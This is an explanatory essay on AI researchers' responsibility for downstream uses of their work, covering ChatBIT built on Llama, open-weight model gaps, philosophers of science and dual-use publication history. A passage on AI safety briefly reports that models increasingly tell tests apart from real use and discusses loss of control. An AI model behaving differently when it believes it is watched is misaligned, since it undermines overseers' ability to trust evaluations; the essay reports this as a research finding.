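# Scientists' Social Responsibility and International Cooperation on AI Safety

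## Background: AI research, its uses and the states involved

Scientists' social responsibility is the idea that researchers bear some responsibility for what other people do with their work, including uses they never intended. The idea is older than computing. In artificial intelligence (AI), it concerns the people in universities and companies who design learning methods, train models and publish results. International cooperation on AI safety, a related political subject, consists of the talks, shared reports and agreements through which scientists and governments of different countries try to keep the technology from doing serious harm.

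### From a paper to a military chatbot

In June 2017 a team at Google published *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a new neural network design called the transformer. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values, called weights. The transformer relies on attention, a mechanism that lets the network identify the words in a text that matter most for its task. The team tested it mainly on translation. It scored 28.4 on BLEU for English to German, more than two points above the best earlier result. BLEU measures how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. The English-to-French version trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips.

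The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, describes several stages between a design and a product. Developers gather and clean data, then spend weeks or months on pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. They then use post-training to reward the outputs they want and penalise the others. Finally, a company adds an interface, filters and tools and puts the product on sale. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, and ChatGPT is the product that OpenAI built around it. Different firms can handle different stages, so the people who trained a model may never meet those who sell it.

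Meta introduced Llama, a family of transformer-based language models, in early 2023. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Meta first released Llama for research and non-commercial use, under a licence that forbade military use. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers from three institutions nevertheless described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built on a version of Llama with 13 billion parameters. The Japan Times (2024) reported that two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. According to GZERO Media, the researchers intended ChatBIT for intelligence analysis, strategic planning and simulation training.

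The adaptation took relatively little computation. Chinese defence researchers working with Llama have used a technique that adds small matrices to the layers of a finished model, so that it learns military vocabulary without anyone retraining the rest. To show that ChatBIT worked, its developers scored it on BLEU, the measure the Google team had used for German and French, and it beat Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama. It also described the United States Army Research Laboratory correctly, while Vicuna did not. The developers ran these tests themselves, against a model of the same size. The results show that the adaptation worked, but they provide little evidence of its usefulness to an army.

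Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state arms maker, also used Llama, according to the Jamestown Foundation. They had Llama 2 choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat, and the reward scores by which they judged the jamming rose by roughly 25 to 31 percent. Police researchers were studying Llama for summarising reports and predicting where officers should go. Meta still restricted who could use Llama, but it opened the model to American military contractors only days after the news of ChatBIT broke, as Fortune (2024) noted.

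All of this is downstream use: any use of a research result, method or model by someone other than the researcher, intended or not.

### The people along the chain

Joseph Redmon did academic research on computer vision at the University of Washington. In *YOLOv3*, Redmon and Farhadi (2018) described a program that finds objects in pictures in as little as 22 milliseconds per image, and they put all the code online. Redmon already had doubts about who was paying for such research and what they wanted from it. Redmon wrote that researchers should consider the harm their work might do and try to reduce it, because "We owe the world that much" (quoted in The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*). In February 2020, with the code already public, Redmon publicly quit this line of research, citing military applications and privacy, according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped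 CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020).

Universities and AI companies are closely connected. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the Beijing firm Z.ai in 2019. By July 2026 its stock market value was about $65 billion, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

A model can pass through several companies before it reaches its users. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two sources who said the American military used Claude, Anthropic's model, in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials had access to Claude through Amazon's cloud for classified work and a platform made by the data company Palantir, according to Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*. An administration official said that Anthropic had asked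 whether its software was used in the raid. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied having raised concerns about it. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon would not let any company dictate the terms of its operational decisions or object to individual uses.

The people and organizations in these cases have different powers. An academic chooses the problem and decides whether to publish. A company researcher makes the model work, but a manager usually decides who gets it and on what terms. The deployer, in these cases Palantir or Amazon, supplies the model to customers the researcher may never hear of. The user gives the model instructions. A state can be both user and customer, and it also writes the laws that bind everyone else involved.

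### What "AI safety" covers

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The most familiar source of harm is misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model to do damage. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups with ties to governments already use AI for scams, blackmail and cyberattacks. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

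AI systems can malfunction and cause harm that nobody intended. For example, a model may invent a fact, write faulty code or give bad advice, and someone relies on it. The danger is greater with agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, because people have less chance to step in before harm occurs.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues class it as a kind of malfunction. Using evidence from before December 2025, they judged that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant areas. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The first finding is now a year old, which is a long time in this field, and the second weakens any reassurance that tests can give.

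How a use of AI is categorised can depend on who is judging it. ChatBIT was clearly misuse under the terms of Meta's licence, but the officers who might rely on it would see it as ordinary defence research and worry about malfunction instead. People who agree that AI should be safe can still disagree about which uses are harmful, and governments disagree about this more than most.

### Frontier models and open-weight models

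A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It loses that label within about a year, as more capable models appear. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organizations do it.

An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. Most frontier companies keep their weights closed and offer access only through an app or a programming interface, which lets them watch for abuse, block users and fix faults for everyone at once. Open-weight models are not necessarily open source, because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and code.

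Open weights let a university study a large model it could never afford to train, a small firm adapt one to a language the big companies neglect, and a hospital run one without sending patients' records to anyone. But once the weights are released, nobody can recall the copies, and a user with modest skill can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues report progress on models that resist such tampering, but also that determined people still get round the protections. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, written for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Lopez Conte (2026) warns that policy has not kept pace with the spread of these models to malicious non-state groups.

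### Who leads at the end of 2026

AI models have quickly become very capable. At the end of 2025, AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. As of December 2026, the leading models often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

The strongest publicly available models are American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models from different years on a single index. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, a level that an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The comparison covers only public models, so the gap with the companies'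 private models may be larger.

Other measurements give other lags, partly because they test other things. Epoch AI, a research group, found in the first months of 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four months on average. In April CAISI put one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, looked only at hacking skills and found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, where earlier open-weight models had trailed by six to ten. (CAISI and UK AISI are both AI safety institutes, a common name for government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.)

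Kimi K3, a predecessor of the present leader, shows why no single ranking should be given too much weight. When Moonshot released it in July 2026, it beat the best American models in one evaluator's tests of building web pages and app screens, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The British and American institutes tested the model together, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks, so China had not caught up in the abilities that most worry security officials.

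This division of labour puts the United States and China at the centre of any cooperation, because American companies reach most new capabilities first and Chinese developers offer much of the same capability for download a few months later. If the present lag holds, the safeguards on an American company's closed model limit access to its capabilities for perhaps three to six months, until people can download a comparable model and remove its safeguards. Chinese restraint alone would not change this much, because even if every Chinese model were gone, Ergo would still be available, six months behind the frontier.

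Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong developers in China. Three companies might conceivably reach an understanding among themselves, but dozens probably could not without their government. Yet the two governments are rivals in this technology, and Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to the cheaper Chinese alternative. Among other countries, Britain tests models, and some thirty governments and international bodies nominated experts to advise on the International AI Safety Report. But the leading developer of each kind of model is in the United States or China.

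### Earlier sciences and the two questions

Scientists in other fields have also had to confront the dangers of their work. After 1945, physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb, or who feared it, argued over their own part in it, and some later met colleagues from the other side of the Cold War at the Pugwash conferences. In the early 1970s the biologist Paul Berg halted a plan to put genes from a virus with suspected links to cancer into a common gut bacterium, and in 1975 some 140 experts met at Asilomar in California to agree on guidelines for such work. Neither precedent fits AI very well, because the strongest AI models belong mostly to companies, while the bomb belonged to governments and the bacteria to laboratories.

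The question of what AI researchers owe the world for the uses others make of their work soon leads to a second one, whether scientists and states can act together when no single researcher's restraint is enough. A researcher who withholds a dangerous result may find that a laboratory in another country publishes it a few months later. The duty to prevent harm then starts to look like a duty to help arrange restraint that others will share. Governments that want to agree on limits also need people who can tell them what the models can do, and those people are mostly the researchers who built them.

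## When a scientist is responsible for what others do

The Google team that designed the transformer helped make ChatBIT possible, since this Chinese military chatbot runs on a model that uses their design. Hardly anyone would blame them for it. Yet Joseph Redmon gave up computer vision research because of its military uses. Deciding whether Redmon was too scrupulous, or whether the Google team deserves more blame, requires an account of when a person is responsible for what someone else does.

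### Cause, role and blame

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), the philosopher Heather Douglas begins by distinguishing causal from moral responsibility. People are causally responsible for whatever their acts help to bring about. They are morally responsible only if they also deserve praise or blame for it. For example, a barley farmer plays a small causal part in drunken fights, but nobody blames the farmer for them.

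Role responsibility comes with a position, as a parent's duties to a child do. Scientists have to report their data honestly, share important results, respond to valid criticism, review one another's papers and train their successors. Few scientists dispute these duties, but they all serve the growth of knowledge, and none concerns what outsiders later do with that knowledge. The disagreement is about whether scientists owe anything more.

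A duty of care concerns the future, so a scientist can have one without being to blame for what has already happened. The Australian philosopher John Forge bases his whole account of science on this difference between duty and blame, as Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir explain in *The Responsible Scientist*, their review of his 2008 book of the same name. Someone who published face-matching code in good faith, with no reason to expect abuse, does not deserve blame when a secret police force adopts it. But the author now knows who is interested in the code, and should think more carefully about the next version.

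### Intention, recklessness and negligence

People are most clearly responsible for what they intend. An engineer who builds a voice-cloning tool so that a gang can impersonate its victims' relatives on the phone intends the fraud. Douglas borrows two categories for unintended harm from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg.

Recklessness is knowingly taking an unreasonable risk of harm. Suppose a team's own tests show that its model helps amateurs break into hospital networks, and the team publishes the weights anyway to beat a rival's launch date. The team is reckless even if it doesn't want any hospital to shut down, because it knows the danger and accepts it for a poor reason. The same risk might be acceptable for a better reason. Douglas gives the example of speeding through a city, which is justified with a badly injured passenger in the car but not for fun.

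Negligence is failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person in the same position would have noticed. Suppose a researcher publishes a program that identifies anonymous writers by their style, thinking only of how literary scholars would use it. If any colleague would have realized that governments could use it to find dissidents, the researcher has been negligent. The harm is partly the researcher's fault even though the program works as planned, because the researcher should have considered this use.

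### Bridgman's case for exempting scientists

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, thought that society should not burden scientists with responsibility for what others do with their work. He published the argument in 1947, when many physicists felt guilty about the atomic bomb. His former student Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, expressed that guilt in *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), where he wrote that "the physicists have known sin". A magazine reported Bridgman's view as "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there." *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (Jalloh, 2024) presents the two remarks together.

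Bridgman wrote that in trying to understand nature "man can dare to accept no handicaps", and that limits on a scientist's tools or subject matter were unthinkable. Taken literally, this ranks knowledge above everything else, which is clearly wrong. As Douglas notes, parents do not hand over their children for chemical testing, however much scientists would learn. In a later book, Douglas also finds a weaker argument in Bridgman, that knowledge is one good among others but so valuable that restrictions on seeking it do more harm than they prevent. Jalloh, who reports the distinction, considers the weaker argument much more plausible.

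On that reading, the argument is serious. Free research has benefited society many times over, often in ways nobody planned, and it depends on people who will follow a question wherever it leads. If scientists must answer for every later use of their work, they will begin to avoid questions whose answers could have alarming uses, or to ask permission before pursuing them, and whoever grants permission will then steer the science. Bridgman saw this danger in the growth of large government projects, which left researchers dependent on a funder's approval. Society can still control the uses directly, since a parliament can ban a weapon without telling physicists what to study. Society would therefore do better to govern the applications and leave inquiry alone.

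Bridgman's own conduct was more complicated. According to Jalloh, he offered to do more for the war effort and then, for Oppenheimer's project, measured how uranium and plutonium behave under enormous pressure, work that contributed to the type of bomb dropped on Nagasaki. In 1946, before a nuclear test at sea, he wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe that scientists should do everything in their power to rule out even a remote possibility that the ocean might explode. He worried most that if they took the chance and the public found out later, people might turn against science and suppress its freedom.

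Jalloh reconciles the letter with the argument by saying that Bridgman objected to duties that others impose on scientists, not to those that scientists take on freely. This position is coherent, but it leaves scientists free not to check whether the ocean will explode.

### Polanyi's argument from unpredictability

Oppenheimer doubted that scientists could carry such a duty even if they wanted to. He argued that nobody can tell what a line of research will eventually do for other people, except that sound work will produce knowledge. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made this doubt part of a theory of how science works.

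*The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares scientists to helpers assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Each watches the pieces the others fit and looks for the next piece they make possible. Nobody knows the finished picture, so a central authority could not direct the work, and trying to would reduce the whole group to the speed of one person. Polanyi wrote that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it", because research advances by steps that no one can predict. Its practical results are even harder to predict because they are by-products of those steps.

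His best evidence was an embarrassing experience of his own. In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC programme where someone asked what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of one, although the theory was forty years old. The atomic bomb became an example within months. If two such well-informed people could not foresee such a use in 1945, Einstein certainly could not have done so in 1905.

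Polanyi was arguing against attempts to steer science towards public benefit, but his point applies equally to harm, because a scientist who cannot foresee a use cannot be negligent in failing to prevent it. However, he explicitly excluded the large amount of research done in industrial and government laboratories. That exception covers the companies that build nearly all the strongest AI models.

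### Douglas's reply

Douglas starts from ordinary morality, in which everyone, including scientists, is responsible for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. A scientist has the same duty of care as a driver, but can do more harm and works in less familiar situations. The duty is to weigh the risk, and Douglas expects the great majority of research to continue, sometimes with changes. The biologists who met at Asilomar, for example, found ways to make gene-splicing safer and then went on with it.

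Jalloh offers a defence of Bridgman, in which science has its own values, chiefly intellectual honesty, and moral and political considerations have no place in judging whether a theory is true. This is persuasive about judging truth, since nobody should call a result false because it is dangerous. But scientists also decide whether to pursue a result, publish it or build something with it, and they can owe other people some care in those decisions even if they keep morality out of judging whether the result is true.

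Douglas accepts that a role can lighten the general duty if someone else takes on the responsibilities it removes. A defence lawyer, for example, need not report a client's past crimes, although other people might have to. This exemption is acceptable because police and prosecutors have the job of uncovering crime. Scientists could claim a similar exemption if another body were weighing the harm their results might do.

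In the United States, the obvious body to take over this duty is the institutional review board, which must approve research on human subjects. But American regulations bar these boards from considering the downstream risks of the knowledge a study produces, as Elisa Hurley wrote for PRIM&R, an association of research ethics professionals. Hurley's account supports Douglas on the facts, since it shows that the main American system does not take over the duty. Stanford University has gone further for AI projects by requiring researchers to set out the possible harm to society, and how they will deal with it, before they can receive certain funding. This scheme takes over part of the duty at the start of a project.

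Douglas thinks a better system could take over the rest of scientists' responsibility only by controlling research from inside. Scientists make choices with social consequences throughout a project, when they adjust a method, classify data or interpret an odd result, and the published paper may show no trace of them. Before the first atomic test, for example, physicists wondered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and Bethe worked out that it could not. No outsider would have known to raise that question. An overseer who took full charge of such questions would need to follow the work at every stage and have the power to change it, which would leave little of the freedom that Bridgman wanted to protect. Scientists must therefore bear the responsibility themselves or give up their autonomy.

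This last step fits a university department better than an AI company. In a company, managers already choose the projects and decide who gets the model, so researchers have already given up much of their autonomy. The duty to weigh harm passes to the managers only to the extent that they actually weigh it, and for that they depend on researchers to tell them how the model behaved in tests and which safeguards failed. Douglas also allows for a middle course, in which scientists hand over part of the duty and give up a corresponding part of their freedom.

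### When someone else does the harm

Research usually leads to harm only when someone else freely chooses to do wrong with it. All the blame may seem to fall on that person, since otherwise a knife-maker would seem to be responsible for every stabbing.

One person's blame for a harm need not reduce another's. A fraudster can be wholly to blame for a fraud while the person who carelessly supplied the tools also deserves some blame. In Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, Douglas applies this to research that makes viruses more dangerous. Someone who released such a virus on the public would be the most to blame, but the scientists who worked out how to make it might also be to blame, especially if the misuse was easy to foresee.

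In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), Forge suggests that weapon designers are responsible for providing a means to kill, but are responsible for particular killings only if they had reason to believe that their weapon would be used in that conflict. For example, Forge does not hold Paul Mauser, who designed a rifle in 1898, responsible for the murders that German killing squads later committed with it in the Soviet Union.

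ChatBIT falls between the knife and virus cases. Meta's licence prohibited military use, so Meta could not claim it hadn't considered the possibility. Whether the release was reckless depends on how much harm Meta should have expected and how much everyone else stood to gain. ChatBIT's test results are weak evidence of serious harm.

### How far ahead anyone can see

Forge accepts only part of Polanyi's argument. As Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir report, Forge points out that scientists routinely rely on the predictable behaviour of atoms, compounds and viruses, and that patent applicants have to foresee a use. But prediction does fail when several lines of research combine to produce something new. Forge concludes that scientists can sometimes, but not always, foresee where their work will lead.

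Polanyi's story can be used against him. When he and Russell could not name a use for relativity, physicists in New Mexico were within months of testing one, the atomic bomb. Forge recounts in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* that the physicist Leo Szilard had been trying since 1935 to find out whether such a bomb was possible. So the story excuses Einstein, and perhaps Polanyi and Russell, but not the people close to the work.

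In AI, many more researchers are close to the uses of their work. Bridgman (1957), in *Some of the Broader Implications of Science*, noticed that the time between discovery and application was getting shorter, which weakens his case for exemption. The atomic bomb came forty years after relativity, whereas ChatBIT came seven years after the transformer and less than a year and a half after Llama. The people who built Llama were still working in the same field, and many could have guessed who would want it.

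Whether scientists are responsible also depends on how precisely they must foresee the harm. A workable standard would require that they be able to name the kind of harm, a plausible route to it and something they could do differently to make it less likely. A duty that required them to predict the specific system would bind no one, since nobody at Google could have predicted ChatBIT by name. But anyone can predict that some army will find some use for any advance in computing, so a duty based on that alone would give researchers no guidance.

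### The reasonable researcher and the junior one

Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed, and Douglas thinks this is easier to determine for scientists than for the general public. Scientists work in close communities and constantly discuss the implications of their results. They also have practice at looking ahead, because they must persuade editors and funders that their work matters. A scientist who can describe in a grant application how a model will help doctors in five years should also be able to imagine how it could be abused.

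The standard is weak when a whole community is careless. If nobody in a field asks about surveillance, a researcher who never thought of it has behaved like everyone else. The reasonable researcher therefore cannot simply be the average one. Forge asks whether a person was in a position to know, and he expects every scientist to know at least that science affects people. On this test, common practice is some evidence of what a researcher should have noticed, but it does not excuse ignoring something obvious.

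The burden can still be unfair. A company can tell an engineer nothing about the customer, set the deadline and leave the release decision to someone three levels above them. Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir criticise Forge for neglecting such pressures, including competition for money and the concealment of information. Forge does discuss employment, and holds that acting in a corporate role reduces blame somewhat but does not remove it, since people choose more or less freely to take the job. A well-known scientist with several offers has a freer choice than a new graduate whose visa depends on one employer.

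The fairest rule matches a person's duty to what they know and can change. A junior engineer who sees a worrying test result should record it and tell a supervisor, and has then done most of what the position allows. Not knowing about the result might have made the supervisor negligent, but ignoring the report is reckless. When hundreds of people each contribute a little, even this rule may leave no one responsible for some of the harm, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

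### A theorem, a method and a surveillance contract

Suppose that in 1950 a mathematician proves that a step-by-step procedure always finds the lowest point of a certain kind of curve. Seventy years later, engineers use the procedure to train a model that selects targets for missiles. The mathematician is part of the cause, but no colleague in 1950 could have described the harm or how the proof might lead to it, and many other people's decisions came in between. So the mathematician is responsible for publishing the theorem but deserves no blame for the missiles.

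Now suppose that a missile company pays for the same theorem today and sees the results before publication. Forge (2008), in *Outcomes of Scientific Research*, considers a similar arrangement and observes that the scientist may well realise that an application will follow, even if it is not the goal. The mathematics has not changed, but Forge argues that pure and applied research differ in their aims and setting, not their content. For example, Galileo studied the same relation between a pendulum's length and its swing that a clockmaker uses. If Forge is right, "it is only mathematics" is a poor excuse, because who is paying and what they want matter more.

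A general training method is harder to judge. The technique that Chinese defence researchers used to adapt Llama also lets a hospital or a small firm adapt a model cheaply. Such research is called dual-use because it can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. The technique's inventors could foresee that some people would adapt models for harmful purposes, but not which people or which models. Since the benefits are large and widely spread, publishing such a method is probably reasonable. But if a few days of testing would show whether the method also removes a model's safeguards, it would be negligent to publish it without ever checking. If it does remove them, the inventors should warn the companies that release open weights. The people who order and build a particular military chatbot are mainly to blame for it.

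In the last case, a company trains a face-recognition model for an interior ministry that is known to jail journalists. The company has almost no excuse, because the harm is specific, the customer has a record, and the company can decline the contract. It remains responsible even though the ministry freely chooses to make the arrests, because the model's purpose is to find people for the ministry. The executives who sign the contract and the researchers who know its purpose are at least reckless. If the contract calls for tracking journalists, they intend to provide the means. An employee who labels the pictures is blameless if the company has told them the system is for airport queues, but they have a duty of care once they learn the truth.

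Knowing the customer does not always lead to blame. If the ministry wanted to use the model, under a court's supervision, to find missing children, the researchers would be just as responsible for the result and would deserve credit for it.

### Forge's case against weapons research

Douglas asks scientists to weigh risks case by case. Forge thinks that weighing the risks can never justify designing weapons. He bases this on what he calls the means principle, under which people who knowingly supply others with a way to do harm act wrongly, except where that harm can be justified. Weapons designers cannot defend themselves by saying that nobody gets hurt in their laboratory, because weapons are made to kill people and destroy things.

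Forge argues that defence against an aggressor does not justify designing weapons, because a design can still be used long after the aggressor is gone. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed his rifle in 1946 to protect the Soviet Union, and sixty years later gunmen in Iraq were killing civilians with weapons made to the same design. Szilard urged the Allies to study the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first, but Germany turned out to have no bomb programme, and the Americans used the weapon on Japanese cities. Forge thinks it was clearly right to supply the Red Army with T-34 tanks against the German invasion. But tanks of the same design were used to crush an uprising in East Germany in 1953, which no designer could have foreseen.

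Forge's position has become stricter over time. In the abstract of an earlier paper, *The Morality of weapons research*, he says that his account is not absolutist. In the Kalashnikov essay, he would still let young scientists design weapons under an immediate threat of aggression, if they kept the rights to the design and had the weapons destroyed afterwards. He admitted that this scheme might be utopian. By 2021 he wanted a ban on all weapons research.

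Jai Galliott, who has worked on military ethics for armed forces, agrees with Forge that designers are responsible for foreseeable uses, but draws the opposite conclusion, that people with the skill to make weapons less harmful ought to use it. For example, a missile could carry software that recognises a Red Cross symbol and calls off the strike. Designers who withdraw may also leave the job to a less scrupulous manufacturer. This is an argument from replaceability, which holds that abstaining changes little because someone else will do the work.

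Forge and Polanyi both argue from ignorance of the future but reach opposite conclusions. Polanyi excuses scientists because they cannot know whether a discovery will do harm. Forge argues that weapons designers know their work does harm but not whether that harm will be justified, so their ignorance counts against going ahead. This is a strong reason to treat weapons differently from theorems, but it does not quite establish a total ban, because the uses a designer cannot foresee include just ones. For a total ban, Forge must also claim that hoping to prevent harm can never justify providing the means to cause harm. People who think reasonable odds of preventing harm are enough will side with Galliott.

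In AI, the argument clearly applies to a targeting system and probably to ChatBIT, which its makers designed for an army. It does not apply to the transformer or Llama, which have a general purpose. But Forge worries that nobody can take designs back when circumstances change, and the same is true of published weights.

### Why good intentions are not enough

Ethics reviewers still tend to ask what researchers intended. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, the bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones argues that this question covers only a small part of researchers' responsibility. During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers built contact-tracing apps to protect public health, but the apps also raised fears of lasting surveillance. AI systems carry a similar risk when they move from research into everyday operations where no single body oversees them, even if nobody involved means any harm.

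Douglas had already argued that good intentions do not excuse negligence. Williams-Jones also considers power, asking who can notice a risk and whether they can act on it. Researchers can see some dangers early, funders reward certain kinds of work, and governments usually regulate after a technology has begun to spread. Williams-Jones wants stronger oversight where the possible harm is greater, but warns against treating every risky project as a sign of bad character, because researchers who expect an accusation will keep their worries to themselves.

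This describes AI companies better than Bridgman's picture of the lone scientist does, but it gives less guidance in particular cases. If everyone is responsible, each person can wait for someone else to act. Douglas's standard is still needed to judge when an individual has failed, and Williams-Jones's question helps explain why a conscientious individual may fail anyway, as when the engineer who finds the dangerous test result has no one to report it to.

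## Dual use: reviewing, limiting and withholding publication

An AI researcher who foresees how others might abuse a result can abandon the work, show it only to people they trust, publish part of it, or publish all of it. Nuclear physicists and biologists faced the same choice decades earlier, and AI researchers have borrowed many of their arguments.

### What counts as dual use

Dual use originally meant having both civilian and military applications. That definition is too broad to guide anyone, because it covers nearly all of computing. An army can sort its targets with the same algorithm that a hospital uses to sort appointments.

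In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014) gives a narrower definition. He says someone faces a dual-use problem if they are deciding whether to create or spread scientific knowledge that could serve both good and bad ends, and the risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether they may go ahead. The last condition excludes the sorting algorithm, because nobody doubts that its inventor may publish it. A program that finds security holes in hospital networks meets it. Editors, funders and governments can face the problem as well as scientists.

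A national biosecurity advisory board in the United States drew a similar line between ordinary dual-use research and a small group "of concern", according to *The Ethical Issues of Dual-Use and the Life Sciences* (Bezuidenhout and Rappert, 2012). A project belongs to that group if people can reasonably expect, on current understanding, that it will yield something others could directly misapply to threaten public health or safety. The board wanted the project leader to make the first judgment on a short form. A rival proposal from the University of Maryland would give that judgment to independent reviewers, because project leaders want their own work to go ahead and often know little about security. But outsiders may miss dangers that only someone close to the experiment would notice, so a sensible system would need both the project leader and independent reviewers.

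Some scientists have denied that they need to consider misuse. Oppenheimer once said that when something is "technically sweet", you do it first and argue about the consequences afterwards. Thomas Douglas responds that knowledge is a tool people can use well or badly, like cleaning chemicals, and most people think a company selling those should consider whether a buyer might make illegal drugs from them. Scientists can respond to a dual-use problem by assessing the likely uses, or try to remove it by finding a way to block the misuse while keeping the benefits.

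### Due care applied to an AI paper

In *Taking due care*, Kuhlau and colleagues (2008) proposed five criteria for deciding which harms life scientists have a duty to prevent. In Bezuidenhout and Rappert's summary, the duty must fit the person's role, lie within their professional abilities and concern harm they could reasonably foresee. Researchers should also weigh a project's benefits against its risks, and ask whether they could reasonably get the same results another way.

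Suppose a university group trains a language model to write scam emails based on what each recipient has posted online. In a trial, volunteers click on these emails twice as often as on ordinary scam emails. The group now has a paper, the training code and the model.

The professor decides what to release and so bears more of the duty than the student who cleaned the data. The group cannot stop email fraud, but it can keep the model off the internet and warn email providers. It can easily foresee that a program that writes scams would be used for fraud. The finding would help companies improve their filters and train their staff, whereas the model would mainly save criminals some work. Other researchers could check the click rates from anonymised records without the model. The criteria therefore favour publishing the finding and withholding the model, at least from strangers.

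Kuhlau and colleagues also hold that individual scientists need not estimate how likely misuse is or how much damage it would do, since this is beyond their abilities. That is hard to reconcile with asking them to weigh benefits against risks, which requires at least a rough idea of both. The argument is also weaker in AI than in biology, because an AI group can often measure part of the risk safely. For example, the scam researchers could ask beginners to write emails with and without the model and compare the results.

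In *Taking due care*, scientists' duty covers only harm that is foreseeable and highly probable. On this view, life scientists should consider the possible harm from their research, protect access to sensitive knowledge and report suspicious activity, but they have no duty to prevent bioterrorism. This limit seems right for scam emails, where misuse is almost certain, but wrong for a result with a one in a thousand chance of contributing to a catastrophe.

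Kuhlau and colleagues later proposed a precautionary principle, under which scientists must take precautions whenever there is "serious and credible concern" about a threat to health or security. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, the philosopher Steve Clarke asked why this principle is needed when ordinary cost-benefit analysis can already account for serious risks. Clarke's objection is strong when researchers can roughly quantify the risk. When they cannot, the principle at least requires them to do something before the uncertainty is resolved, though it does not determine how much. Williams-Jones warns that too much precaution would constrain research through fear.

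### Szilard's campaign of 1939 and 1940

The physicist Leo Szilard feared a German atomic bomb and tried to persuade his colleagues to keep dangerous results secret before any government asked them to. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the campaign from letters, cables and interviews.

Szilard had suggested in Britain in 1935 that physicists in a few friendly countries share results on nuclear chain reactions only with one another. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind. They also suspected he wanted money because he had patented the chain reaction, although he had done so to control the idea.

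In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium atoms could split. If each split released enough neutrons, they could split more atoms and start a chain reaction. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

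On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. Szilard warned of a possible bomb and said that a cable would follow if American physicists agreed on secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French concluded that Szilard had probably given up the idea. In March they published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

Szilard's group at Columbia had found the same thing independently. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay its papers, and at the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Scientists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would postpone printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and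 a competing group in Washington agreed to hold back its future papers. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but went along with it.

Joliot-Curie's group declined for several reasons:

- Joliot-Curie believed in open exchange among scientists of all countries.
- The group doubted that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented promise, especially one proposed by two little-known refugees.
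- If a rival published first, the group might lose the funding it needed to develop nuclear power.
- Private copies would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.
- A bomb seemed many years away, because nobody had yet seriously considered separating the rare type of uranium that would make one practical.

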